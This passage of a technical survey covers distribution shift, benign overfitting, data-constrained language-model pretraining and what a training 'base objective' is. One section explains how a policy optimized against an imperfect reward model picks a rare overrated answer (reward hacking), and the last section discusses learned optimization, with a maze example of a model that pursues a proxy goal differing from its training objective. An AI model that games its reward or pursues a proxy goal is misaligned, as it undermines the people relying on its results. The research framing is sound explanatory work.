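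On Waterbirds and CelebA, regularization alone made ordinary training perform worse on the rare group. A regularized network cannot fit every example, and ordinary training fits the rare group poorly because its few examples add little to the average loss. Worst-group training changes which examples the regularized network fits poorly. In most cases, worst-group training lowered average accuracy by one to three points.

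The method needs a group label for every training example and a deployment distribution that is a mixture of those groups. The generalization gap also remains larger for small groups. In the Waterbirds network with a strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images in the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding C/√n_g to the loss of a group with n_g examples, where C is a constant the developer tunes. This adjustment is a version of Vapnik's structural risk minimization with groups in place of classes of models.

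### Stored noise under a new distribution

Early stopping has a second advantage under distribution shift because it fits less of the noise in the training data. A benign interpolator fits all of that noise, using directions in which the training inputs vary little. This is harmless only if the inputs also vary little in those directions in deployment, which the training data can't guarantee.

Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, calculated the effect for linear regression. Suppose deployment multiplies the variance of the k strong directions by α and that of the weak directions by β. If the strong and weak directions themselves stay the same, the noise adds an excess risk of about

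$$\sigma^2\left(\alpha\,\frac{k}{n} + \beta\,\frac{n}{R_k}\right),$$

up to constant factors, where R_k is the effective number of weak directions. In the earlier example with a million weak directions, the two fractions are 0.01 and 0.001, which gives 0.011σ² without a shift. If each weak direction varies a thousand times as much in deployment, its variance is still only a hundredth of that of a strong direction, but the excess risk rises to about 1.01σ². Noise that cost almost nothing under P has doubled the lowest possible risk under Q.

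More weak directions make the fit more robust, because they divide the noise into smaller parts. Their number also determines which shifts are harmful. For example, a shift might double the variance of the strong directions and cut that of the weak ones to a tenth. With a million weak directions, this shift raises the excess risk from 0.011σ² to 0.020σ². With 2,000, most of the error comes from the weak directions, so the same shift lowers the excess risk from about 0.51σ² to 0.07σ².

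Mallinar and colleagues saw both effects when they fitted linear interpolators to a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Blurring the test images reduced the variance of the inputs and made the models more accurate than on the original test set. Adding random noise to the images increased the variance in the weak directions and lowered accuracy. Neural networks followed the same pattern when the inputs had more dimensions than there were training examples. When they did not, as is usual for image networks, both kinds of shift raised the error, but the shifts that are beneficial in theory raised it less.

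Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, dropped the assumption that the directions stay the same. They found that the source needs many weak directions, but in deployment only the overall amount of variation outside the strong directions matters. In the example, the fitted noise leaves a squared coefficient of about 0.0001σ² in each weak direction, so on average it adds 0.0001σ² times the total variance of those directions in deployment. A total variance of 10,000 adds σ², whether it is spread over a million directions or concentrated in one.

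A penalty on large coefficients only partly solves the problem. Tang and colleagues construct cases in which ridge regression has an excess risk of order 1/n on the source, but no choice of penalty brings its excess risk in deployment below the order of 1/√n when deployment inputs vary equally in all directions. A penalty strong enough to suppress the noise in the weak directions also shrinks the useful coefficients. *Principal component regression* avoids this by estimating the strong directions from the inputs, discarding the others and then fitting without a penalty. Its excess risk in deployment is of order 1/n in the same cases, provided that the true relation involves only the strong directions. If the weak directions also affect the outcome in deployment, neither method can recover their effect, because the source data contain little information about it.

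### A few examples from the place of use

A developer who has some labelled examples from Q can use them to adjust a model trained on the source data. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, analysed an interpolating version of this method. They first find the minimum-norm fit to the source data, then move to the closest set of coefficients that fits the deployment examples exactly. The second step replaces the source model in the directions that the deployment examples span and leaves it unchanged in all other directions.

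The source model brings useful information but also its own noise and any difference between the true coefficients in the two places. For inputs that vary equally in all p directions, Kim and colleagues give the exact condition under which n_P source examples help:

$$\frac{\|\beta\|^2 - \|\delta\|^2}{\sigma^2} > \frac{p}{p - n_P - 1}.$$

Here β is the vector of true coefficients in deployment, δ is the difference between the source coefficients and β, and σ² is the noise variance in the source.

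Suppose there are 1,000 coefficients and 50 deployment examples, with ‖β‖² = 10, ‖δ‖² = 4 and a noise variance of 1 in both the source and deployment data. Using the deployment examples alone gives an excess risk of 9.6. Adding 591 source examples, the number that minimizes the risk, reduces it to 7.6. Adding 900 raises it to 13.1, because the source fit is then close to the double-descent peak and very noisy.

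Some shifts help. If the source inputs vary more than the deployment inputs by the same factor in every direction, the noise from the source shrinks by that factor and the bias stays the same. Kim and colleagues call this a "free-lunch" shift. Similarly, an experimenter can measure a slope more accurately by spreading the inputs widely. Since a developer rarely knows δ, Kim and colleagues choose among several sources by cross-validation on the deployment examples. In their simulations with benign spectra, this method beat a minimum-norm fit to all the pooled data, which was badly damaged by shifts between the sources.

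### Models that tie on held-out data

Developers often have no labelled examples from Q and can rely only on the held-out score. Suppose every brown mango at the first market is soft and every green one is hard. A model that uses colour and a model that uses softness make identical predictions on every mango there. They get equal scores on a held-out set of any size from that market, but one of them may be badly wrong at a market that sells hard brown mangoes.

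D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline *underspecified* if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data. They trained networks that differed only in their random seed and ran *stress tests* on them, using deliberately altered or specially selected data. ImageNet networks with almost the same accuracy on ordinary test images differed much more on some kinds of corrupted images. Networks that detect eye disease scored similarly on photographs from familiar types of camera, but their scores varied more on photographs from a type absent from training.

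R_S cannot distinguish between interpolating models, and even exact knowledge of R_P would not distinguish between models with the same population risk. The random seed determines which of these models training produces, and the developer can find out which one it is only from data unlike the source.

### Accuracy on the line and its exceptions

Ties of this kind can occur even when there is a strong trend among models whose held-out scores are far apart. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues (2021) evaluated many kinds of models on pairs of original and shifted test sets. On most pairs, including the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, the models' two accuracies lay close to a straight line when plotted on rescaled axes, so a model with higher accuracy on the source usually had higher accuracy under the shift. Accuracy was still almost always lower under the shift, and finding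 where the line runs requires labelled examples from Q. The paper also reported weak correlations on some datasets, including one of tissue images from different hospitals.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney and colleagues trained networks in a way that encouraged them to rely on different features. On several datasets, the networks that scored better on the source data did worse under the shift. They argue that earlier studies missed such cases because researchers had already selected their models for high source accuracy.

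The Waterbirds results contain a reversal of this kind. Ordinary training reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% on the worst group, while worst-group training with early stopping reached 93.2% and 86.0%. A developer who picked the model with the higher average held-out score would have picked the one that fails on waterbirds over land. The background is informative under P, so a model that ignores it loses some accuracy there. A positive trend can hold across models that use the background to a similar degree, but fail when the comparison includes a model that does not.

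The trend is still hard to improve on in practice. Reddy and colleagues review studies in which ordinary empirical risk minimization, with careful selection among the trained models, matched or outperformed methods designed for distribution shift. An earlier study of 16 tabular datasets found that models using every available input did better on both source and shifted data than models restricted to inputs that plausibly cause the outcome. Reddy and colleagues' explanation is that an input can carry information about a hidden cause of the outcome even if it is not a cause itself.

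### Predicting deployment risk without labels

Several methods try to estimate a model's accuracy under a distribution shift using unlabelled deployment inputs. One sets a confidence threshold on held-out data. If the model is 90% accurate on that data, the threshold is the confidence level that 90% of its predictions there exceed. If only 75% of its predictions exceed the threshold in deployment, the estimated accuracy is 75%.

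*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. Most of the methods ranked performance well when the shift was a synthetic corruption, such as added noise or blur, the kind that earlier studies had mostly tested. They generally failed on natural shifts, such as new camera locations, backgrounds or populations. No method of this type can work for every shift. For example, after the switch to mangoes that are best when green, the colours are the same as before, so the buyer's model would be just as confident and the estimate would not change.

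Other methods use only the trained model and the source data. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) studied measures that researchers use to predict the generalization gap, such as how sharply the training loss rises when the parameters change slightly. They tested whether these measures also predict the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Measures that worked on clean images did not reliably work on corrupted ones, and the best measures varied with the architecture and the type of corruption. Measures of sharpness and of sensitivity to the input were among the better ones. The researchers caution that a model with a small gap can have low accuracy on both sets, so a measure that identifies models with small gaps may not identify the best one to deploy.

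Testing on a shift that resembles the expected one has given more encouraging results. *No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) examines models that imitate climate simulations. Developers train these models on past weather and use them for a warmer future, from which no data exist. But the data also shift between seasons every year, while the laws of physics stay the same. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues trained up to 200 small networks to predict rainfall, once on the cooler season and tested on the warmer one, and once on 1979–1988 and tested on 2019–2025. In three of four regions, network designs with lower error in the seasonal test also had lower error in the test across decades. The relation was unreliable where the long-term change was small compared with the seasonal one.

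This works because someone knew enough about the problem to pick the right comparison. The seasonal error can be used to rank the designs, but it does not measure their error in 2060.

### Shift that the model causes

In all these cases, Q exists before the model is deployed. Sometimes, though, deploying a model or optimizing against it changes the data it receives. For example, a developer trains a reward model on answers written by an existing language model, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This second round of training moves the language model's *policy*, its rule for choosing answers, away from the distribution on which the reward model was accurate.

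Suppose a reward model scores every usual answer to a question correctly, and the best of them has a true reward of 0.8. One odd answer has a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives it 1. If the odd answer makes up one in 10,000 of the training data, the reward model's expected error is only 0.0001. But a policy that maximizes predicted reward will always choose the odd answer, so its *regret*, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, is 0.8. In importance-weighting terms, the policy gives the odd answer a weight of 10,000 because the reward model overrates it.

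*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret. It also proves that, for any fixed expected error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model with that error can lead to a policy with high regret. Both results hold because what counts as low enough depends on how rarely the data cover the answers that optimization might find. In the example, if the expected error were 0.00001, the odd answer could be overrated by at most 0.1, and the policy would not choose it. But if the odd answer made up only one in a billion of the data, the same expected error would allow any mistake on it.

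Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy close to the original model. The penalty limits the size of the weights, and a strong enough one would keep the odd answer in the example rare. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems can still occur with such penalties.

Predictions can also change the behaviour of the people they describe. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) named this *performative prediction*. Suppose the buyer publishes the forecast a, and sellers respond to a high forecast by bringing in unripe fruit, so the share of good mangoes becomes 0.9 − 0.5a. A forecast of 0.7 lowers the share to 0.55. Retraining on the new data gives a forecast of 0.55, which raises the share to 0.625. Further rounds settle at 0.6, where the forecast equals the share it produces and retraining no longer changes it.

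Perdomo and colleagues call such a point *performatively stable*. It need not have the lowest risk when the sellers' response is included. In this market, a forecast of 0.575 has a slightly lower expected loss, 0.239 instead of 0.240, because it leads sellers to bring more good fruit, which makes the outcome easier to predict. Retraining will not find this forecast, since each round treats the latest data as fixed. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the population responds weakly enough to the model. If the sellers' share of good fruit fell by more than the forecast rose, each round of retraining would overshoot the stable point by more than the last.

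## Language models: one pass through the data, then many

Most of the networks described so far went through a small training set many times. For years, developers of large language models had more text from the internet than they had the computing power to train on. They could give a model new text at almost every step, which comes close to the conditions under which stochastic approximation lowers R_P. Now that computing power is growing much faster than the supply of text, researchers are again studying how to train on a finite sample.

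### Training on fresh text

In *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Each training example is a passage (2,048 tokens long for OpenAI's GPT-3), and its loss is the average logarithmic loss over its tokens. As long as each passage is a new, independent draw from P, the gradient of its loss is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of R_P.

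A single pass also changes what the training loss measures. The program calculates the loss on each batch before using that batch to update the parameters. During the first pass, the reported loss therefore always comes from text that has not yet influenced the parameters, so it estimates R_P. R_S for the finished model is its average loss over all the text it was trained on, and training in a single pass never requires computing it.

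GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens in 2020, fits this description fairly well. The largest version had 175 billion parameters, but its validation loss stayed close to its training loss. The gap grew only slightly with model size and training time. OpenAI thought most of it arose because the training and validation text differed in difficulty, not because the model overfit.

### Copies, mixtures and a limited supply

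The web contains many copies of the same texts. If P is the distribution of random web pages, a press release on a thousand sites is more likely to be drawn, and training on every copy still follows the gradient of R_P. A developer who cares about distinct texts would count the later copies as repeats, because the parameters already depend on that text. Removing near-duplicates shrank OpenAI's datasets by about 10% on average.

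Copies of held-out text in the training set can also make test results unreliable. A bug left some benchmark text in GPT-3's training set, and OpenAI did not report results on several language-modelling benchmarks because the training set contained almost all of their text.

OpenAI also designed the source distribution. It used a classifier to filter Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for pages that resembled a curated collection. It then drew more often from the sources it considered better.

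| Source | Share of collected tokens | Share of training tokens | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

For GPT-3, R_P is the expected loss on this mixture. The shares act like importance weights, but they reflect a judgement about quality because nobody knew the ratio of deployment text to collected text. Lowering R_P may therefore lower R_Q less than it would if the shares were based on that ratio.

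The table also shows that GPT-3's training was not quite a single pass, since roughly a fifth of the training tokens were repeats. The sources OpenAI preferred were mostly small, so the run went through Wikipedia more than three times while using less than half of Common Crawl. OpenAI accepted a little overfitting in exchange for better training text.

### The same network on fresh and reused images

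Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, measured how much a network loses by reusing examples. They trained each network twice, with the same code and the same number of steps. One run went through 50,000 images 100 times, and the other went through 5 million images once. If f_t is the model after t steps on reused images and g_t is the model after t steps on fresh ones, then

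$$R_P(f_t) = R_P(g_t) + [R_P(f_t) - R_P(g_t)].$$

The first term on the right depends on how fast the network learns from fresh data. The bracketed term, which they call the *bootstrap error*, is the increase in error from reusing data. This decomposition is still informative after a network has fitted its sample, unlike the split into R_S and a generalization gap.

CIFAR-10 is too small for this comparison, so Nakkiran and colleagues generated 6 million similar images with an image model and labelled them with a classifier that was 98.5% accurate. They compared the two runs until the network trained on reused images classified 99% of its training set correctly. They measured the *soft error*, which is 1 minus the probability the network gives to the correct label. The two runs ended with similar soft errors for a wide range of architectures. Across 500 randomly generated networks, the difference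 was often within 3%.

In the early-stopping example, the mango buyer's average population risk was 0.224 after ten steps with the same ten mangoes and 0.231 after 50. With ten new mangoes at every step, it was 0.216 after ten steps and 0.211 after 50, so the gap between these two runs also started small and then grew.

These results suggest that inductive bias may help a network predict well by letting it lower R_P quickly, before it has fitted its sample. In one experiment, a convolutional network and a fully connected network both fitted nearly all of the 50,000 training images, but the convolutional network did much better on new images, even though the fully connected one could represent all the same functions. The convolutional network also learned much faster from fresh images. On this view, a larger training set helps mainly by delaying the point at which the network fits everything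 and stops improving. It remains unexplained why some networks learn quickly from fresh data and why reusing data works nearly as well as using fresh data.

The runs can agree in soft error but differ in error rate. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong at random. With unlimited fresh data, a network would learn to give the usual label a probability of 0.9, so its soft error would be 0.18 and its error rate 0.10. A network that fits its noisy sample behaves more like a random draw of a label with full confidence, so both its errors are 0.18.

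The two runs of an image network differed greatly in logarithmic loss, because the network trained on reused images became overconfident. Language models train on this loss, so the finding does not carry over to them directly. The bootstrap error was also larger with small samples or without data augmentation, and it can be large in linear regression. In *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?*, Paquette, Adlam and colleagues (2022) derived an exact prediction of this error for high-dimensional least squares.

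### More computing power than text

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that the computing power developers use for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the amount of web text grows by 3%. They asked how best to train on a fixed amount of text if computing power were unlimited. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text and measured the loss on held-out text from the same source.

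With the usual settings, a few passes lowered the held-out loss of a 300-million-parameter model, but too many raised it, even though the training loss kept falling. Even with the best number of passes for each size, the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million, and the lowest held-out loss was about 3.75.

The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay setting. With the usual setting of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.001, this is 0.01% per step. Kim and colleagues tuned the setting together with the learning rate and the number of passes:

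| Parameters | Weight decay | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

For the two largest models, the best weight decay was about 30 times the usual value. Held-out loss then fell steadily with size, roughly as

$$3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}},$$

where N is the number of parameters in billions. A model of unlimited size would therefore reach 3.43. This agrees with the theory of linear regression, where the double-descent peak disappears under the best penalty.

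Several smaller models together did better than one large one. Kim and colleagues trained models that differed only in their initial weights and the order of the data, then combined them into an *ensemble* by averaging their log probabilities for the next token. Three models with 300 million parameters each were enough to reach a loss below 3.43, the limit for a single model.

| Method | Held-out loss |
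|---|---|
| Usual settings, best model | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited size | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings chosen for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 |

Perplexity falls from about 43 in the first row to about 24 in the last. With the usual settings, a developer would need 5.17 times as much text, about a billion tokens, to reach a loss of 3.17. Strong weight decay alone reduces the text needed by a factor of 2.29.

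The losses in every row but the first are extrapolations. The last is especially uncertain because it comes from fitting a curve to the limits of other fitted curves. The models Kim and colleagues actually trained still show large savings, of 2.09 times for a single 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3.75 times for an ensemble of five.

A developer can train a single model to use in place of the ensemble. Kim and colleagues had eight models generate text, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on that text mixed with the original 200 million tokens. The new model's held-out loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model of the same size trained only on the original text.

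The approach also helped with a more practical task, in which Kim and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 3.2, a 3-billion-parameter model, on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, while a single model trained with the standard settings on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. The gain came from smaller batches, repetition and ensembling; strong weight decay did not help here.

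### Scaling laws for repeated text

Developers use *scaling laws* to predict the loss of a large model from many small training runs. The best known, called the Chinchilla law, has the form

$$R_P \approx E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

for a model with N parameters trained once on D tokens. E estimates the lowest population risk any model could reach, so the other two terms are the excess risk that comes from having too few parameters and too little text.

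In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues extended the law to repeated text by counting repeated tokens at a discount. If a model makes k passes over U different tokens, their law replaces D with

$$U\left[1 + r\left(1 - e^{-(k-1)/r}\right)\right],$$

where r is a constant fitted to the data. With r = 15, for example, four passes are worth 3.7 passes' worth of fresh text, and no number of passes is worth more than 16. A similar discount applies to parameters beyond those that the text can support. This formula allows repetition to become useless but never harmful, because the effective amount of text always grows with k. Kim and colleagues note that Muennighoff's group knew of runs in which the loss rose, and left most of them out when fitting the law.

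Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count repeated tokens in full but add a penalty for overfitting:

$$R_P \approx E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(kU)^{\beta}} + c\,(k-1)\,\frac{N}{U}.$$

Each pass lowers the third term by less than the previous pass did, but raises the last term by the same amount every time. The predicted loss therefore reaches a minimum after some number of passes, and larger models reach it sooner. In hundreds of runs with up to 16 passes, this one-constant penalty fitted much better than the 2023 law. A version with more constants, in which each pass adds a larger penalty than the one before, fitted better still.

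The two laws also lead to different choices of model size and number of passes. For 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of computation, the best choice is 950 million parameters and seven passes under the 2023 law, and 2.2 billion parameters and three passes under the new one. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models and got a perplexity of 19.3 for the smaller and 17.7 for the larger.

Researchers can use the constant c to compare training settings. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced c by about 70%, which helps explain why Kim and colleagues found such strong decay useful. In a single pass, however, the stronger decay gave a higher held-out loss at every compute budget, so it helps only when the data are repeated enough for the reduction in the repetition penalty to outweigh that increase. Lovelace and colleagues fitted the law to models of up to a billion parameters, so it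 may not hold for much larger ones.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measure the value of repeated text directly rather than fitting a law to estimate it. Suppose a model makes two passes over 100 million tokens and ends with the same loss as one that trained once on 190 million. The second pass's 100 million repeated tokens were worth 90 million fresh ones, so each has a value of 0.9.

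In Chai and Xiong's experiments, a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The value fell in later passes, and fastest when there were few training tokens per parameter. After eight passes, the average value was zero or below with five training tokens per parameter, repeats included, but still about 0.65 with 300. About a quarter of the multi-pass runs that they could compare with a single pass over the same text ended with a higher loss, an outcome the 2023 law cannot represent.

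These results also explain why studies disagree about whether larger models overfit after fewer passes through the data. When every model trained on the same billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of text grew in proportion to the model, the best number barely changed. Larger models overfit sooner in the first case because they have less text per parameter.

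The order of the repeats also matters. Repeating each part of the text several times before moving on to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with spreading the same repeats across the run. Such a schedule is far from the independent draws that stochastic approximation requires.

### Accepting a higher training loss

When text is scarce, some of the most useful changes make the model fit its training text less well. The simplest is to train for fewer passes over that text, which is a form of early stopping.

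Smaller batches can have the same effect. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes for each batch size. The best held-out loss was 3.124 with 512 passages per batch and 2.977 with 64. Late in training, the run with smaller batches had a higher training loss (R_S) but a lower held-out loss (an estimate of R_P).

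Min suggests that small batches help because their noisier gradients make it harder to fit the details of the training text. Noise cannot be the whole explanation, because batches of 16 are noisier still but eventually led to a lower training loss and a higher held-out loss than batches of 64. Min attributes this to the larger number of updates. For least squares, Paquette and colleagues prove that the noise in stochastic gradient descent never lowers the expected population risk compared with following the exact gradient. Their theorem does not cover non-convex losses such as those of language models, so noise may still help there.

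Training with small batches is also slow, because the updates have to happen one after another. Min extrapolates that a model with 70 billion parameters could take over 20 years to reach its near-optimal stopping point on 10 trillion tokens.

A developer can also vary the text between passes. Min reshuffled the documents and joined them into new passages for each pass, which lowered the held-out loss from 3.124 to 3.064 with large batches but only from 2.977 to 2.971 with small ones.

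Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens. Its held-out loss reached a minimum of 4.015 after 16 passes. They then replaced 15% of the input tokens with random ones, with different errors on each pass, but kept the original tokens as the correct answers. The model therefore had to predict real text from a partly wrong context. Its lowest loss on ordinary held-out text fell to 3.841, after 28 passes.

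Predicting half of the passages backwards gave a minimum of 3.910, and sometimes predicting a token further ahead gave 3.870. The best combination of all three changes reached 3.805. With any of them, the gradient steps follow the loss on altered examples instead of R_S, so the developer deliberately gives up some fit to the actual text. Altering the examples too much can remove the benefit. When the model had to predict tokens one to five places ahead equally often, the minimum was 4.016, no better than ordinary training. Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of only 0.033, so augmentation may help less when weight decay is strong.

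They took the idea from *diffusion language models*, which learn to restore randomly masked tokens and so rarely face exactly the same problem twice. These models tolerate far more repetition, but they also eventually overfit. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve in which held-out loss first falls and then rises with the number of passes. It predicts that a 10-billion-parameter model could make about 1,100 passes over a trillion tokens before the loss rose, though this is a very long extrapolation.

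Weight decay is a less clear case than augmentation or small batches. In the runs that Kim and colleagues compared, R_S and R_P both fell more slowly at first with strong decay but ended lower than with the usual setting. The lower R_S is unexpected, because weight decay pulls the parameters away from the values that fit the training text best.

The best settings for ensemble members go in the opposite direction. Kim and colleagues got the lowest limit for the ensemble's loss when each member made twice as many passes as the best single model of its size and used half the weight decay. They think that such members overfit more but learn different things from the text. With these settings, one member with 300 million parameters had a held-out loss of 3.71, compared with 3.57 for the best single model, but the ensemble's limit fell from 3.34 to 3.27.

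## Whether training can have an objective it never computes

The term *base objective* comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines it as the criterion that a training procedure uses to select among possible models. In 2021 someone on an AI safety forum asked what GPT-3's base objective was. The people who replied disagreed, even though OpenAI had described the training data and the loss in detail.

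"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses the term "base objective" because a trained model might itself pursue some criterion, which could match the base objective in training but differ from it elsewhere. In the paper's example, a developer rewards a model for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. A model that has learned to reach doors and one that has learned to reach red things do equally well in training, but they behave differently in a maze with blue doors and red objects. The model that heads for the red objects has failed there only if the base objective covers mazes outside the training set.

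### Four candidates for GPT-3

All the candidates use the logarithmic loss on the next token. They differ in the text over which they average it.

| Text in the average | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Passages the run processed | No weight on any other text |
| The whole dataset, in OpenAI's chosen proportions | No weight on new text, and some weight on pages that never affected the model |
| The distribution behind the dataset | Someone has to say which distribution that is |
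| Text that GPT-3 meets in use | Nobody had it during training, and many prompts have no single correct continuation |

The difference between the first two rows is large in practice, because the run covered only 44% of the filtered Common Crawl pages. The distribution behind the dataset could be typical web text of 2019, or OpenAI's filtered and reweighted mixture, extended to pages that OpenAI never collected.

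The person who asked the question objected that if the base objective covers only training text, as the narrow answers hold, GPT-3's performance on any other prompt is undefined, so by definition the model cannot depart from its base objective in use. One respondent accepted this consequence, holding that there is no fact about what training signal GPT-3 received from a text it never saw, only about what signal it would have received. Another proposal was to leave the ambiguity unresolved and worry about models that depart from every reasonable reading of the base objective.

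Anyone can still calculate GPT-3's logarithmic loss on a page written yesterday, but the narrow answers give that page no weight. Its weight in R_S is zero, so two models can have the same R_S even if one predicts the page well and the other produces nonsense there.

### The loss the program computes

The most literal answer is that the objective is whatever loss the code calculates. Anyone can find out which loss that is by reading the code, and this answer correctly accounts for what training does when the code contains a mistake. If a typo reverses every outcome in the mango buyer's program, training moves the prediction to 0.6 instead of 0.4, whatever the buyer intended.

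Taken strictly, though, this answer also excludes R_S. Stochastic gradient descent calculates the loss on one example or one batch at a time. For a single good mango, the loss is lowest at a prediction of 1, and for a single bad one, at 0. The buyer's run goes through ten such losses and ends at 0.4, which minimizes none of them, and no step calculates the average loss of 0.24.

The updates do not even need the value of the loss. The buyer's rule moves the prediction by a fraction of y − a without squaring that difference, so deleting the line that prints the loss would leave every prediction unchanged.

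So anyone who says that R_S is the objective of such a run already accepts an objective that the program never computes. They have a good reason to use R_S, because it describes what many small calculations add up to, but they cannot reject R_P on the grounds that the program never computes it.

### The quantity the updates lower on average

Bengio says in the same 2012 chapter that the objective of learning is not to minimize training error, and he calls the training criterion a *surrogate* for the error on new examples. He also claims that learners on non-repeating data optimize the error on new examples directly, because each update uses an unbiased estimate of that error's gradient. This suggests more generally that the objective is whatever the updates lower in expectation.

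The expected training step depends on what is allowed to vary. Suppose the buyer starts from a guess of 0.5 and picks the first entry in the notebook at random. If the notebook is held fixed, the average is over its ten entries, and the first step on average moves the prediction down towards 0.4, which is a descent step on R_S. If the notebook can vary, the average is over all the mangoes that the first market could have supplied, and the same line of the program on average moves the prediction up towards 0.7, which is a descent step on R_P.

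Counting any quantity that goes down as an objective is also a problem. As the buyer's prediction moves from 0.5 to 0.4, the risk at the first market rises from 0.25 to 0.30, and the risk at the second market, R_Q, falls from 0.25 to 0.20. The run lowered R_Q only by luck, since the buyer had no data from the second market. A useful definition has to separate quantities that a process happens to lower from quantities whose changes it follows.

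### What people choose the procedure for

One could also call R_P the objective because people use gradient descent to lower it, and a lecturer in a course published by MIT OpenCourseWare tells students that R_P is all they actually care about. Hubinger and colleagues allow for this view by distinguishing what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for. A bottle cap keeps water in because a designer selected it for that purpose, but the cap itself performs no search.

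This explains why developers check held-out scores and change the pipeline when those scores are poor, but it does not describe the updates. Two buyers with the same notebook and program will both arrive at 0.4, even if one shops at the first market and the other at the second.

### Doing without objectives

Some AI safety researchers think that talking about objectives confuses more than it clarifies. They separate the *physical loss*, the calculations a computer performs during training, from the *mathematical loss*, the idealized function that theorems describe. The physical loss changes the parameters, but in their view it does not "represent" a goal, and developers should ask what kind of model those changes will produce.

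This warning about trained models is sensible, because a model that has had low loss throughout training need not aim at low loss, as the maze example shows. But the warning leaves open whether the training process tracks R_S, R_P or neither, since that does not depend on what the finished model aims at.

A more radical argument from the same discussions is that gradient descent does not minimize the loss at all. It stops wherever the gradient is zero, which can happen at a maximum or at a *saddle point*, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. On this account, it treats all such points alike, so it actually minimizes the size of the gradient.

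A small change to the mango program shows what is wrong with this. Suppose the program stores a parameter w and predicts a = w². With the same ten mangoes,

$$R_S = (w^2 - 0.4)^2 + 0.24, \qquad \frac{dR_S}{dw} = 4w(w^2 - 0.4).$$

The gradient is zero at w = 0, where the loss has a local maximum of 0.40, and at w = 0.63, where the loss has its minimum of 0.24. Starting from w = 0.1, gradient descent with small steps moves away from w = 0. The size of the gradient rises from 0.16 to 0.39 before it falls, while the loss falls throughout. A process that minimized the size of the gradient would instead have moved to the local maximum at w = 0.

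*Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) proves a general result of this kind for smooth functions. With a random start and small enough constant steps, gradient descent almost surely reaches a local minimum or lowers the function without limit. The theorem assumes that the function curves downward in some direction at every zero-gradient point that isn't a local minimum, as it does at w = 0 in the example. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the result to functions whose zero-gradient points form continuous sets instead of being isolated.

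These theorems concern exact gradients, and a local minimum may still have a high loss. Without the assumption about curvature, checking whether a point is a local minimum can be computationally intractable. All perfect fits have the same training loss, so gradient descent can't select among them by that loss. But it distinguishes minima from maxima, so "lowers R_S" describes a run on a fixed sample better than "lowers the size of the gradient".

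### Changing the market before and after sampling

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for separating luck from tracking. It counts a system as trying to influence a quantity only if the system would adapt when its actions had different effects. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

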